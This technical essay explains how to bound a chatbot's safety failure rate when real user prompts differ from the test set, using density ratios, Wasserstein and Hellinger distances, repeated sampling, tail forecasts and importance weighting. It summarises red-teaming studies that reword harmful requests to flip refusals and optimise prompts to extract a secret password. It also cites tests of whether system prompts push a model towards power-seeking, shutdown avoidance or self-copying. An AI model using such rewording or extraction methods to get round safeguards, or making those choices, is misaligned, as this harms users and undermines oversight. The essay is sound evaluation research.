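Suppose Q(x) ≤ G · P(x) for every prompt x. Then P(x) − Q(x)/G is never negative and sums to 1 − 1/G, so it can be rescaled into a distribution. P is therefore a mixture of Q, with share 1/G, and that rescaled distribution. Conversely, if Q makes up a share a of P, then a · Q(x) ≤ P(x), so the density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is at most 1/a.

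Suppose a developer tests a model on 3,000 prompts drawn from last year's traffic and sees no failures. The failure rate is then below 1% for every group that sent at least a tenth of that traffic, whether nurses, teenagers or people who write in French. The developer doesn't need to label these groups or have thought of them. The limit is 10% for a group that sent 1% of the traffic and 100% for one that sent 0.1%, since the smaller group could have sent all the failing prompts and nothing else.

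*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) applies this idea to testing a finished model. The evaluator chooses some attributes, such as age and race, and the method estimates the average loss of the worst group of a given size that those attributes can define. It uses one part of the data to predict the loss from the attributes, and another part to average the highest predictions and correct for prediction errors.

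The result depends heavily on which attributes define the groups. If they include the whole input, a group can consist only of inputs the model gets wrong. If they include only language and topic, the model fails less often on the worst group, but the result then assumes that prompts with the same language and topic follow the same distribution in the test and in use. This assumption also caused trouble for request classes.

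Their medical example is predicting the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. They compared four models on data from 4,788 patients and let the groups depend on every recorded feature. A simple linear model did as well as more complex ones, even on the worst 5% of patients. But all four did badly on those patients, with a prediction loss up to six times the average.

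A group of 5% corresponds to a density ratio of 20, so its loss could in principle have been twenty times the average. It was lower because prediction errors are spread over many patients. Rare all-or-nothing failures can all fit inside a group that small, and the failure rate there is then the full twenty times the average.

Li and colleagues also run the calculation in reverse, fixing the highest acceptable loss and finding the smallest group size for which the worst group's loss stays within that limit. They call this size a certificate of robustness. For all-or-nothing failures, it is the test's confidence limit divided by the acceptable failure rate. With a confidence limit of b = 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 1%, it is 10%.

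### Prompts the test could never have drawn

The group reading also shows that the bound covers users only if they are part of the tested population. If P gives a prompt zero probability, its probability in deployment must also be zero, however large the density-ratio limit G is, because G times zero is zero. Chi-squared and KL divergence both divide Q(x) by P(x), so they are infinite if users send a prompt that the test could not have drawn.

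Total variation has no such division. A population in which 10% of prompts are entirely new is at a distance of 0.1 from the tested one. Kuhn and colleagues relate this distance to Huber's contamination model from robust statistics, in which a fixed share of a dataset comes from an arbitrary unknown source. For a chatbot, this means assuming that up to a tenth of the prompts could be anything, and the limit of 10.1% is reasonable under that assumption.

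Excluding the new prompts from a total variation family wouldn't lower the limit, because the same 10% of traffic could shift to old prompts on which the model fails. A finite test cannot rule out such prompts. KL divergence admits new prompts only if P and Q are swapped in its formula.

New prompts are a practical concern because people will ask about medicines approved after the test and events that haven't happened yet. The problem is worse if the developer tests on a fixed list of 3,000 questions and treats that list as P. Every population within any density ratio of P then sends only questions that appear word for word on the list.

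A developer can allow for some new prompts. Suppose all but a share d of the traffic comes from a population with a density ratio of at most G, and the rest could be anything. The failure rate is then at most (1 − d) · G · b + d. With b = 0.1%, G = 10 and d = 0.1%, the limit is 1.1%. This keeps most of the advantage of the density ratio, provided new prompts are that rare.

### Letting similar prompts stand in for new ones

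Assuming that the model fails on every new prompt is pessimistic when most new prompts resemble tested ones. Wasserstein distance takes this resemblance into account. Kuhn and colleagues describe the two distributions as piles of sand, with one reshaped into the other by moving the sand as little as possible. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the sand travels. A new prompt close to a tested one therefore adds much less to it than an entirely unfamiliar prompt does.

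This yields a limit on failures only if nearby prompts have similar failure probabilities. Suppose that q(x) changes by at most L for each unit of distance between prompts. Moving the prompts by an average distance of w can then raise the failure rate by at most L · w, so

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + L · w.

How useful the limit is depends on L. If distance is the number of words changed, and changing one word can turn a refusal into dangerous instructions, L is 1 per word. A population whose prompts differ from the test prompts by an average of 0.1 words then has a limit of 10.1%, which is no better than the limit from total variation. If people rephrase whole sentences, the limit is 100%. A distance based on meaning might give a lower limit, but only if the chatbot responds similarly to prompts with the same meaning.

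Experiments suggest that a model that responds safely to a request often, but not always, does so when the request is reworded. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) used five versions of each of 370 harmful requests: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They sent every version to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests that were safe in the original wording produced an unsafe reply in another.

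Chance does not explain these changes. When Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times with the randomness setting at zero, none of the 370 verdicts changed from safe to unsafe. Yet the average rate of unsafe replies across the five models stayed between 8% and 13% for every wording. Some rewordings made a request more dangerous and others made it less dangerous, and these effects largely cancelled out.

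Those models are now old, but *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found the same kind of instability in a set of models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, with five paraphrases of each. On average, all five replies were safe for 53% of the requests, all five were unsafe for 21%, and the replies were mixed for 25%. These requests lie near the boundary of what a model should answer, so the share with mixed replies is probably much higher than it would be for ordinary traffic.

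Models that check other models' messages can also be unstable. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), rewording a refusal changed Llama Guard 3's safety score by as much as 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the average score for each wording stayed above 0.95 in nearly all the listed cases.

Other results are more reassuring. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that English paraphrases changed the verdicts of guard models that monitor AI agents at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a placebo condition did. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared four models' choices on 262 prompts with their choices on a paraphrase of each, and detected no reliable shift in the average.

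The two sets of results are compatible because the average can stay stable even when results on single prompts change. The Wasserstein limit requires every pair of nearby prompts to have similar failure probabilities, and a few exceptions are enough to make L large. For most guards in the guard experiment, paraphrases further from the original changed no more verdicts than closer ones. A limit proportional to distance would describe such a guard poorly, even though the guard rarely changes its verdict.

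If users reworded prompts at random, a developer would not need the smoothness assumption. The developer could measure how often a random rewording turns a pass into a failure and add that rate to the limit. At a rate of 1.4%, a limit of 0.1% would become 1.5%. But the Wasserstein family also contains populations in which people settle on wordings that make the model fail, and the average over random rewordings does not bound their failure rate.

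One version of the distance limits how far each prompt may move, instead of the average distance they move. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst-case rate is then the share of test prompts that have at least one failing prompt within the permitted distance. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to 14.9% of the requests in their original wording and to 27.8% in at least one of the five wordings. More wordings could have raised the second number but not lowered it, so testing rewordings gives a lower limit on the worst-case rate, not the upper limit a certificate would need.

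### Limits for large neural networks

The smoothness requirement also made these methods hard to use on large models. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) removed it by switching to Hellinger distance, whose square is half the sum of (√P(x) − √Q(x))² over all inputs. The method needs only the model's losses on a sample, and it works for any loss with a known maximum.

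For a radius of ρ, their limit on the error rate is

e + 2ρ(1 − ρ²) · √((2 − ρ²) · e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e).

With e = 0.1% and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 3.0%. It would still be about 2% if e were zero, because a population within a Hellinger distance of 0.1 can draw 2% of its inputs from outside the tested population. Hellinger distance therefore has the same weakness as total variation when failures are rare.

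Weber and colleagues calculated limits at 99% confidence for image classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photographs, and on the smaller CIFAR-10. They did the same for language models of the time, using 2,000 Yelp reviews and 10,000 sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset. They reported that their ImageNet limits were the first below the trivial maximum for a model and dataset that large.

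Across 100,000 random changes in the mix of categories for CIFAR-10 and Yelp, the measured error rates stayed within the limits, with a clear gap. Part of the gap exists because random changes seldom produce the worst case, and because the limits also cover many changes that don't alter the mix of categories.

The comparison of the Hellinger bound with two Wasserstein methods used artificial data and small networks because neither Wasserstein method could handle the larger ones. The Wasserstein bounds became looser as the networks grew, while the Hellinger bound hardly depended on network size. The Wasserstein methods need an upper limit on how sharply the network's output or its gradient can change, and calculating the limit for the output exactly is intractable for common types of network.

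These experiments used ordinary classifiers, with error rates far above 0.1%. Weber and colleagues accounted for sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how rare failures are. After 3,000 tests without a failure, it gives an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate at 99% confidence, whereas the Clopper-Pearson limit is 0.15%. A chatbot developer would get a tighter bound by putting the Clopper-Pearson limit directly into the Hellinger formula.

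Later work on language models has mostly used such families to improve models. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, train models on human preferences while guarding against changes in those preferences, with separate versions for Wasserstein, KL and chi-squared families. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, searches for model instructions that keep working when the inputs change.

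Some work provides guarantees for narrower questions. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) bounds the error rates of a detector of AI-written text, and the bound loosens as the Wasserstein distance grows between the calibration texts and the texts the detector is later used on. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) derives a Wasserstein bound for models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies models against random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning, which is close to the case of random rewording. None of these papers bounds how often a chatbot fails across a family of user populations.

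### Choosing the radius

The test results cannot determine the radius, because they would be the same whether accountants or teenagers later used the product. Duchi and Namkoong call the choice of distance and radius an important open question.

Duchi and Namkoong suggest two rules of thumb for training. One is to split the available data into dissimilar groups and choose the settings that work best on the worst group. The other is to use a small dataset from a population known to be harder than average. Both treat variation within existing data as a stand-in for future change, and they state that the formal guarantee covers only the chosen family of populations.

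Li and colleagues base the group size on the smallest group they want to protect. To cover patients aged 50 or over of every race, they find the smallest such group in the warfarin data, which is 5% of the patients, and protect all groups of that size. A chatbot developer could do the same with the smallest group of users that the company has promised to serve well. This works for groups already in the test population but doesn't help with users who arrive later.

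A sample of real prompts would help, but using it to estimate the distance between the test and deployment populations is difficult. Weber and colleagues describe estimating Hellinger distance from data as largely an open problem, even though it needs no labels. The largest density ratio is even harder to estimate, because one rare prompt can determine it. Suppose a prompt has probability one in a billion in the test and one in 100,000 in deployment. The ratio is 10,000, yet a sample of 3,000 real prompts has a 97% chance of missing that prompt. Such a prompt adds at most 0.001 percentage points to the failure rate, so it makes sense to move it into the share d of traffic that could be anything and choose G for the rest.

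The developer can also publish limits for a range of ratios without lowering the confidence level, since all the limits are correct if b is. With 3,000 tests without a failure and an acceptable failure rate of 1%, an assessor has to judge whether any kind of prompt could become more than ten times as common as it was in the test.

A developer can easily allow for too small a ratio and claim a limit that is too low. In the earlier example of a website for parents, questions about children's doses became 100 times as common, which added one percentage point of failures. A developer who had run 15,000 tests without a failure and allowed for a ratio of 100 could have claimed a limit of 2.0%, enough to cover the added failures. If the developer had allowed for a ratio of only 10, the claimed limit would have been 0.2%, and the true failure rate would have exceeded it.

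## Failures spread over many prompts and failures concentrated in a few

The density-ratio bound multiplies the tested failure rate by G because it allows for the worst arrangement of failures, in which a few prompts always fail and the rest never do. Some chatbots' failures may be spread much more evenly across prompts.

Two chatbots can have the same 0.1% failure rate on the test distribution but spread their failures across prompts differently. System A has a 0.1% chance of failing each time it is asked any prompt. System B always fails on 0.1% of prompts and never on the others. If a tester draws prompts at random from the test distribution and asks each one once, each test has a 0.1% chance of failing with either system, so no number of such tests can tell them apart.

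Suppose users may send any prompt up to 100 times as often as the test did. System A still fails 0.1% of the time, because it fails at the same rate on every prompt. System B's failure rate can reach 10%, and if the limit is 1,000 times instead of 100, it can reach 100%.

System A is more vulnerable to repetition. A user who sends it one prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure, whatever the prompt is. Repeating a prompt to System B does not raise the chance of a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* addresses repeated prompting, including by AI agents that retry a task automatically.

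### The exact worst case

Under a density-ratio limit of G, the most damaging population sends only the prompts with the highest failure probabilities. It can drop all the others once the remaining prompts make up 1/G of the test distribution, since each of these can then be G times as common. Therefore

worst-case failure rate = average of q(x) over the worst 1/G of prompts.

Li and colleagues use the same average for prediction losses, and note that finance calls it conditional value-at-risk. They also give a second form of it, which is easier to use in proofs. For any threshold η,

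R(Q) ≤ η + G · (average under P of the amount by which q(x) exceeds η).

This bound holds because q(x) is never more than η plus its excess over η, and prompts where q(x) exceeds η can become at most G times as common. The lowest bound over all choices of η is the exact worst case. Setting η to 0 gives the earlier bound, G · R(P), which is exact for System B. For System A, setting η to 0.1% leaves no excess, so the bound is 0.1%.

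The next table adds two systems that lie between A and B. All four have the same failure rate on the test distribution.

| System | Worst case at G = 10 | G = 100 | G = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Fails 1% of the time on a tenth of prompts | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Fails 10% of the time on 1% of prompts | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| B: always fails on 0.1% of prompts | 1% | 10% | 100% |

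### Asking the same prompt again

Li and colleagues had to predict average losses from attributes, but a chatbot tester can learn about q(x) directly by sending the same prompt again. If the tester collects two replies per prompt, both replies fail for one prompt in a million under System A and for one in 1,000 under System B.

Statisticians study the same problem with coins of unknown bias. In an example from *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017), someone flips each of many coins twice, and each of the four possible outcomes occurs for about a quarter of the coins. Nearly all the coins must then be fair, although two flips reveal very little about any single coin.

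Estimating the full distribution of the coins' biases takes many more flips. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) proves that when each coin is flipped only a small number of times, t, the error is of order 1/t, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With ten replies per prompt, the guaranteed error would be of order 0.1, and averaging over the worst 1/G of prompts can multiply it by G. This guarantee is far too weak for failure rates near 0.1%.

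An upper limit on the worst case is cheaper to get. Suppose the tester sends 30,000 different prompts once each, then sends every prompt that failed another 100 times. Call a prompt a repeater if it fails the first time and then at least twice in the 100 further replies. Let r(x) be the probability that prompt x turns out to be a repeater. Whatever the value of q(x), it exceeds r(x) by less than one percentage point, because a prompt that often fails will almost certainly fail again when repeated. It follows that

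R(Q) ≤ 1% + G · (average of r(x) under P).

If the tester finds no repeaters among the 30,000 prompts, the 95% limit on the average of r(x) is 0.01%. The failure rate is then at most 2% for every population with a density ratio of up to 100.

For System A, about 30 prompts would fail the first time, so the repeats would add about 3,000 replies, bringing the total needed for the 2% limit to about 33,000. There is an 87% chance that none of the 30 is a repeater. With one reply per prompt, no number of tests could justify a limit below 10%, since System B, whose true worst case is 10%, would produce the same results. If the tester applied the procedure to System B, all of the roughly 30 failing prompts would be repeaters, and the limit would be about 14%.

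Repeating prompts can't replace a large sample of different ones. If the sample misses a prompt that always fails, further replies to the other prompts won't reveal it. Even if every reply passes, the upper limit on the failure rate is no lower than with one reply per prompt.

### What repeated sampling finds in real models

Real models seem to lie between the two systems. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports tests of Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts with 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are. The model's decision about whether to comply was the same every time for 68% of the prompts and varied for the other 32%.

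In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to each of five models, repeating each request 10,000 times. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

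These figures are reliable only if the judge is very accurate. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once, even if the model never failed. The figure for Olmo was 18%, so the judge's actual error rate was probably well below one in 10,000, at least on that model's refusals.

The failure probabilities were also very uneven. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around refusals. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%.

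### Forecasting the highest failure probabilities

At deployment scale, users will send prompts that are too rare to appear in any test. Jones and colleagues try to forecast how high q(x) will be for these prompts. They convert each test prompt's elicitation probability, q, into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln q).

The score rises with q and keeps very small probabilities on a manageable scale. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values, describes three general shapes for the upper tail of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, in which high scores follow a straight line:

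ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to a share of 1/n. This gives the failure probability that one prompt in n should exceed, which they use to forecast the highest failure probability among n prompts.

A straight line means that each tenfold increase in n shrinks the exponent of q by the same fraction. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a q of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a q of at least 10^−4, so the exponent shrinks by a third. Extending the line gives a q of at least about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, for one prompt in 10,000, and about 1.7% for one in 100,000.

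Their misuse experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions. Sampling enough replies to all of them would have taken too much computation, so most experiments used the probability that the tested model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, which takes only a single pass through the model to compute.

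The researchers made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results for tens or hundreds of thousands. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The last column shows the error for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Forecast | Error of the fitted tail | Error of the bell curve |
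|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability of any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set failure probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Overall, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, some of the others must have been wrong by much more. The fitted tail's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve's.

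A smaller experiment came closer to measuring actual misuse. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, although probabilities large enough to measure by sampling leave less room for error.

They also tested whether the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, could make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose harmful actions. They used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, along with 100,000 system prompts. The forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts based on the bell curve.

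In these experiments, the "test" and "deployment" prompts were separate samples from the same generated collection. This satisfied the method's assumption that both come from one distribution. For real deployments, Jones and colleagues hope that past traffic or a small trial release will be representative. (OpenAI replays real traffic for a similar purpose in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).)

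A density-ratio limit could relax this assumption. If no prompt is more than G times as common in deployment as in testing, the share of prompts above any given q can grow by at most a factor of G. The value that one deployment prompt in n exceeds is therefore no higher than the value that one test prompt in G · n exceeds. To allow for a ratio of 100, a developer would extend the line by two more orders of magnitude. In the example above, the forecast for 1,000 deployment prompts would rise from 0.01% to 1.7%. The forecast would still have no confidence level, and it would depend more on the line staying straight.

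### When the test lacks the riskiest kind of prompt

The line can give a wrong forecast even when the population doesn't change. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the forecast's error into several parts. One is random noise, which usually makes the forecast too high. Another comes from curvature in the tail, which can make it too high or too low. A third makes it too low when the deployment prompts happen to include a rare, riskier kind that the test sample missed.

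One test of the method used real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The failure probability was the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models tested, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

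They address this by training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. To keep the model from becoming riskier, they block any adjustment signal that would raise a prompt's failure probability.

The main language experiment is a game in which Qwen3-0.6B must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts end in text that an algorithm optimised to extract the password. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. Training reduced the average squared error on new passwords from 3.08 to 0.07 squared orders of magnitude. It also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

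In another experiment, the test sets contained only the mildest of five families of prompts, and the deployment sets contained only the other four. The mild prompts never had more than a 0.7% chance of revealing the password, while the optimised ones exceeded 50% for 25 of the 40 passwords. The untrained model's forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases, and the squared error rose to 13.83, a typical miss of 3.7 orders of magnitude.

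Training with the same split reduced the squared error to 0.46. But the training used prompts from the deployment families, and Schwarzer and Niekum state that the experiment doesn't test an unforeseen change. A density-ratio limit would not have helped the untrained model either, because the deployment families had zero probability in the test.

The training can also damage a model. In the first runs on the toxic WildChat prompts, the models' replies to ordinary prompts collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks. A gentler version of the training cut the squared error to about a third, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

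### Estimating a very small failure probability

Forecasts from the upper tail require q(x) for individual prompts, and small values take many replies to measure. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), a reliable estimate of a probability near one in 100,000 may take about a million replies to one prompt. Several methods from 2026 need fewer replies because they make failures more common and then correct the estimate for that change.

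Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations so that it complied more often. They then weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They directly sampled only 10,000 replies per prompt for comparison, so they could not directly check their estimates far below one in 10,000.

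Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method from statistical physics. They cut generated text at some point, have the model rewrite the rest, and keep or reject the new version using a rule that favours the rare property. They tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, looking for text that is unusually hard to read. They could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than 4.2 million direct samples could, while generating about the same number of words. Their main experiment used a single prompt. To cover many users' prompts, they suggest combining such estimates with the extrapolation of Jones and colleagues.

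Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, extrapolate a model's failure rate from less safe versions of it. They blend the next-word scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy that no longer refuses, and measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request. They find that the logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share of the blend grows. By extending the line to the original model, they identified which requests it would sometimes answer, using up to 30 times fewer replies than direct sampling.

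A reader's comment on their work describes how the extrapolation could underestimate the failure rate. Suppose the original model insults users with one word once in 100,000 replies and with another once in a million, while the unsafe copy uses only the rarer word. The extrapolation would then leave out the more common insult and give a rate about ten times too low.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that needs labels at only one point on the line. The method reverses and exaggerates the effect of safety training until failures are common, then labels a single batch of replies. It uses the word probabilities of the failing replies to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes at that point, which gives the slope. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With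 about 1,000 labelled replies, the method worked for failure probabilities down to about one in 100,000, but it requires full access to the model before and after safety training.

These methods would save little in the procedure with 30,000 prompts, where repeats account for only about 3,000 of the 33,000 replies. Most of the replies there are needed to find rare prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits Wu and Hilton with applying importance sampling to the prompts themselves, so that dangerous ones appear more often in the test. To correct for this, the tester must know how likely each prompt was under the original distribution. Wu and Hilton worked with formally specified distributions, but a developer who samples real traffic doesn't have those probabilities.

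## Using a sample of real prompts to correct for the difference

A developer who has a sample of real prompts can adjust the test results to reflect users' actual requests, rather than bound the failure rate for every population within some distance of the test.

The simplest way to use such a sample is to send the prompts to the chatbot and judge the replies. This may not be possible on a large enough scale, because human labels cost money and some prompts may be too objectionable to show to annotators, as Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prompt Risk Control*. In that case, the developer has failure labels for the test prompts but only the text of the real ones.

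Methods for this situation assume covariate shift, meaning that users' prompts differ from the test prompts but each prompt's failure probability, q(x), stays the same. For a chatbot, this requires using the same model, standing instructions and standard for judging replies as in the test.

### Weighting the test results

Importance weighting counts each test result in proportion to how much more common its prompt is in deployment. The weight is the density ratio, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), and the failure rate in deployment equals a weighted average over the test distribution:

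R(Q) = Σ P(x) · w(x) · q(x), summing over all prompts x.

Nobody knows Q(x) or P(x) for individual prompts, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. The developer mixes equal numbers of test prompts and real prompts and trains the classifier to tell them apart. If it gives a prompt a 75% chance of being real, prompts like it are about three times as common in deployment as in the test, so the weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

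The developer then adds up the weights of the failed tests and divides by the number of tests. Suppose medical questions make up 10% of 3,000 test prompts but 30% of real ones. Each medical question has a weight of 3 and every other prompt a weight of 0.78. If the chatbot fails on four medical questions and two other prompts, the unweighted failure rate is 0.2% and the weighted estimate is 0.45%.

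Like density-ratio limits, weighting needs overlap: any prompt that users might send must have had some chance of appearing in the test.

### Why large weights are a problem

Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 1% of real traffic but only one in a million test prompts, so each such prompt gets a weight of 10,000. A test of 3,000 prompts has a 99.7% chance of containing none, in which case the estimate leaves out up to one percentage point of failures. If the test contains one and the chatbot fails on it, that failure adds 333 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

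Statisticians often summarise how much precision is lost to uneven weights as an effective sample size, which is the number of tests divided by the average squared weight. The formula uses squared weights because they determine the variance of the estimate, as in the deployment-weighted scores of *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026). *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also uses the sum of squared weights in its limit for covariate shift.

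The effective sample size can be misleading when failures are rare. In the earlier example where class 3 grew from 0.2% to 10.2% of prompts, the average squared weight is 6.0, so 3,000 tests have an effective size of about 500. Putting 500 into the rule of three gives a limit of 0.6%. This calculation is the unsafe Ehrenberger formula in another form. A safe limit has to allow for the largest weight, 51, as well as the average squared weight.

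If no test failed, the weighted estimate is zero whatever the weights are, so the limit must be calculated from the worst set of failures the tests could have missed. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failing prompts make up at most 0.1% of the test distribution, and in the worst case they are the prompts with the highest weights. If 10% of the test distribution has a weight of 10, the limit is 1.0%, the same as for an unknown population with a density ratio of up to 10. Knowing the weights lowers the limit only when the highest ones are very rare. If 0.01% of the test distribution has a weight of 10 and all other weights are at most 2, the limit falls to 0.28%.

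One remedy is to cap the weights. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) gives a method for learning capped weights from samples, and the number of samples needed depends on the cap. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that capping makes estimates less variable but generally biases them. Capping a weight can only lower the estimated failure rate, so the bias is toward underestimating failures. A cautious developer would treat real traffic whose weight exceeds the cap like entirely new prompts and add its whole share to the limit. In the example with a weight of 10,000, this adds one percentage point.

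### Choosing a system prompt or threshold

Developers can often change how a system behaves without retraining it, for instance by rewriting its system prompt or making it answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Risk control is a way to choose one of these settings that keeps the failure rate within a limit, at a stated confidence level.

The developer tests every candidate, calculates an upper confidence limit for each, and keeps those whose limit is low enough. Testing more candidates makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the calculation must account for how many there are. With 20 candidates and 95% overall confidence, the simplest correction divides the 5% error probability by 20, which leaves 0.25% for each candidate. A candidate then needs about 6,000 tests without a failure to reach a limit of 0.1%, compared with 3,000 if it were the only one.

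Some methods control only the average failure rate over all the calibration samples a developer might have drawn. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to covariate shift by weighting the examples. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) explains that such a guarantee may fail for the particular sample drawn. A developer has only one sample, so a limit with a stated confidence level is more useful.

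Zollo and colleagues applied risk control to system prompts. In one experiment, they used 3,500 user queries to compare 20 prompts for the language model Flan-T5-XXL. They required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies would have a toxicity score no higher than 0.05. The prompt with the best helpfulness score did not meet this requirement. With that prompt, the model suggested a way to sabotage a roller coaster, a request it refused when given the prompt selected using risk control. The requirement allowed up to 7.5% of replies to exceed the toxicity limit, far more than a failure rate of 0.1% would allow.

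The method has also been extended to covariate shift. A classifier first produces a confidence range for each weight, and the midpoint serves as the estimate. Rejection sampling then keeps each labelled example with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight, so the remaining examples are distributed roughly like the real prompts. The extended method calculates the usual limit from these examples and loosens it to allow for errors in the weights.

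Rejection sampling discards a lot of data. If the largest weight is 10, it keeps about 300 of 3,000 tests. If none of those 300 failed, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.0%, before allowing for errors in the weights.

To test the method, Zollo and colleagues used 40,000 scored examples from a dataset of conversations with an assistant and 38,961 unscored prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies. They wanted to bound the median toxicity score for the unscored prompts.

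| | Median toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Limit calculated without a correction | 0.00078 |
| Limit after the correction | 0.01541 |
| Value measured on held-out prompts | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected limit was slightly too low. The corrected limit was valid but nearly 19 times the measured value, even with tens of thousands of examples on each side. Its overall confidence was 90%, because the weights and the toxicity limit each had a 5% chance of error. The median is also much easier to bound than the frequency of rare failures.

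### Differences that the weights miss

A classifier usually works on a representation of each prompt, such as a list of numbers from a language model or counts of different types of word, rather than on the raw text. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that a compact representation can make weights easier to estimate, provided it keeps all the information that matters.

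*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) studies what happens when the representation misses a difference between prompts that affects whether the model fails. Suppose two wordings of a request that a chatbot should refuse have the same representation, but the chatbot refuses only the first, and users prefer the second. The classifier gives both wordings the same weight, so the weighted estimate of the failure rate is too low.

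Populations can also differ in information outside the text, such as who wrote the prompt. A chatbot that receives only text cannot react to this information, so the difference matters only if it affects whether a reply counts as a failure. For example, a reply about alcohol might be acceptable for an adult but not for a child.

The method starts with a weighted estimate and adds a safeguard, a second model that predicts the chance of failure from a prompt's representation. The estimate is the average prediction for the real prompts, corrected using the weighted prediction errors on the test prompts. Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because it is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right, but hidden differences between the real and test prompts can make both wrong.

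The correct weight and the correct failure probability would each use the hidden information. The bias in the estimate is the average product of what the two are missing, which leads to the bound

R(Q) ≤ weighted estimate + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

The last two factors can be estimated from the data:

- σ is the typical error in predicting failures from the representation (the square root of the average squared error).
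- ν is the square root of the average squared weight. It equals 1 if the weights show no difference between the populations, and dividing the number of tests by ν² gives the effective sample size.

The other three depend on the hidden information:

- C_Y² is the share of the squared prediction error that the hidden information would remove.
- C_D² is the proportion by which the average squared weight would increase if the weights used the hidden information.
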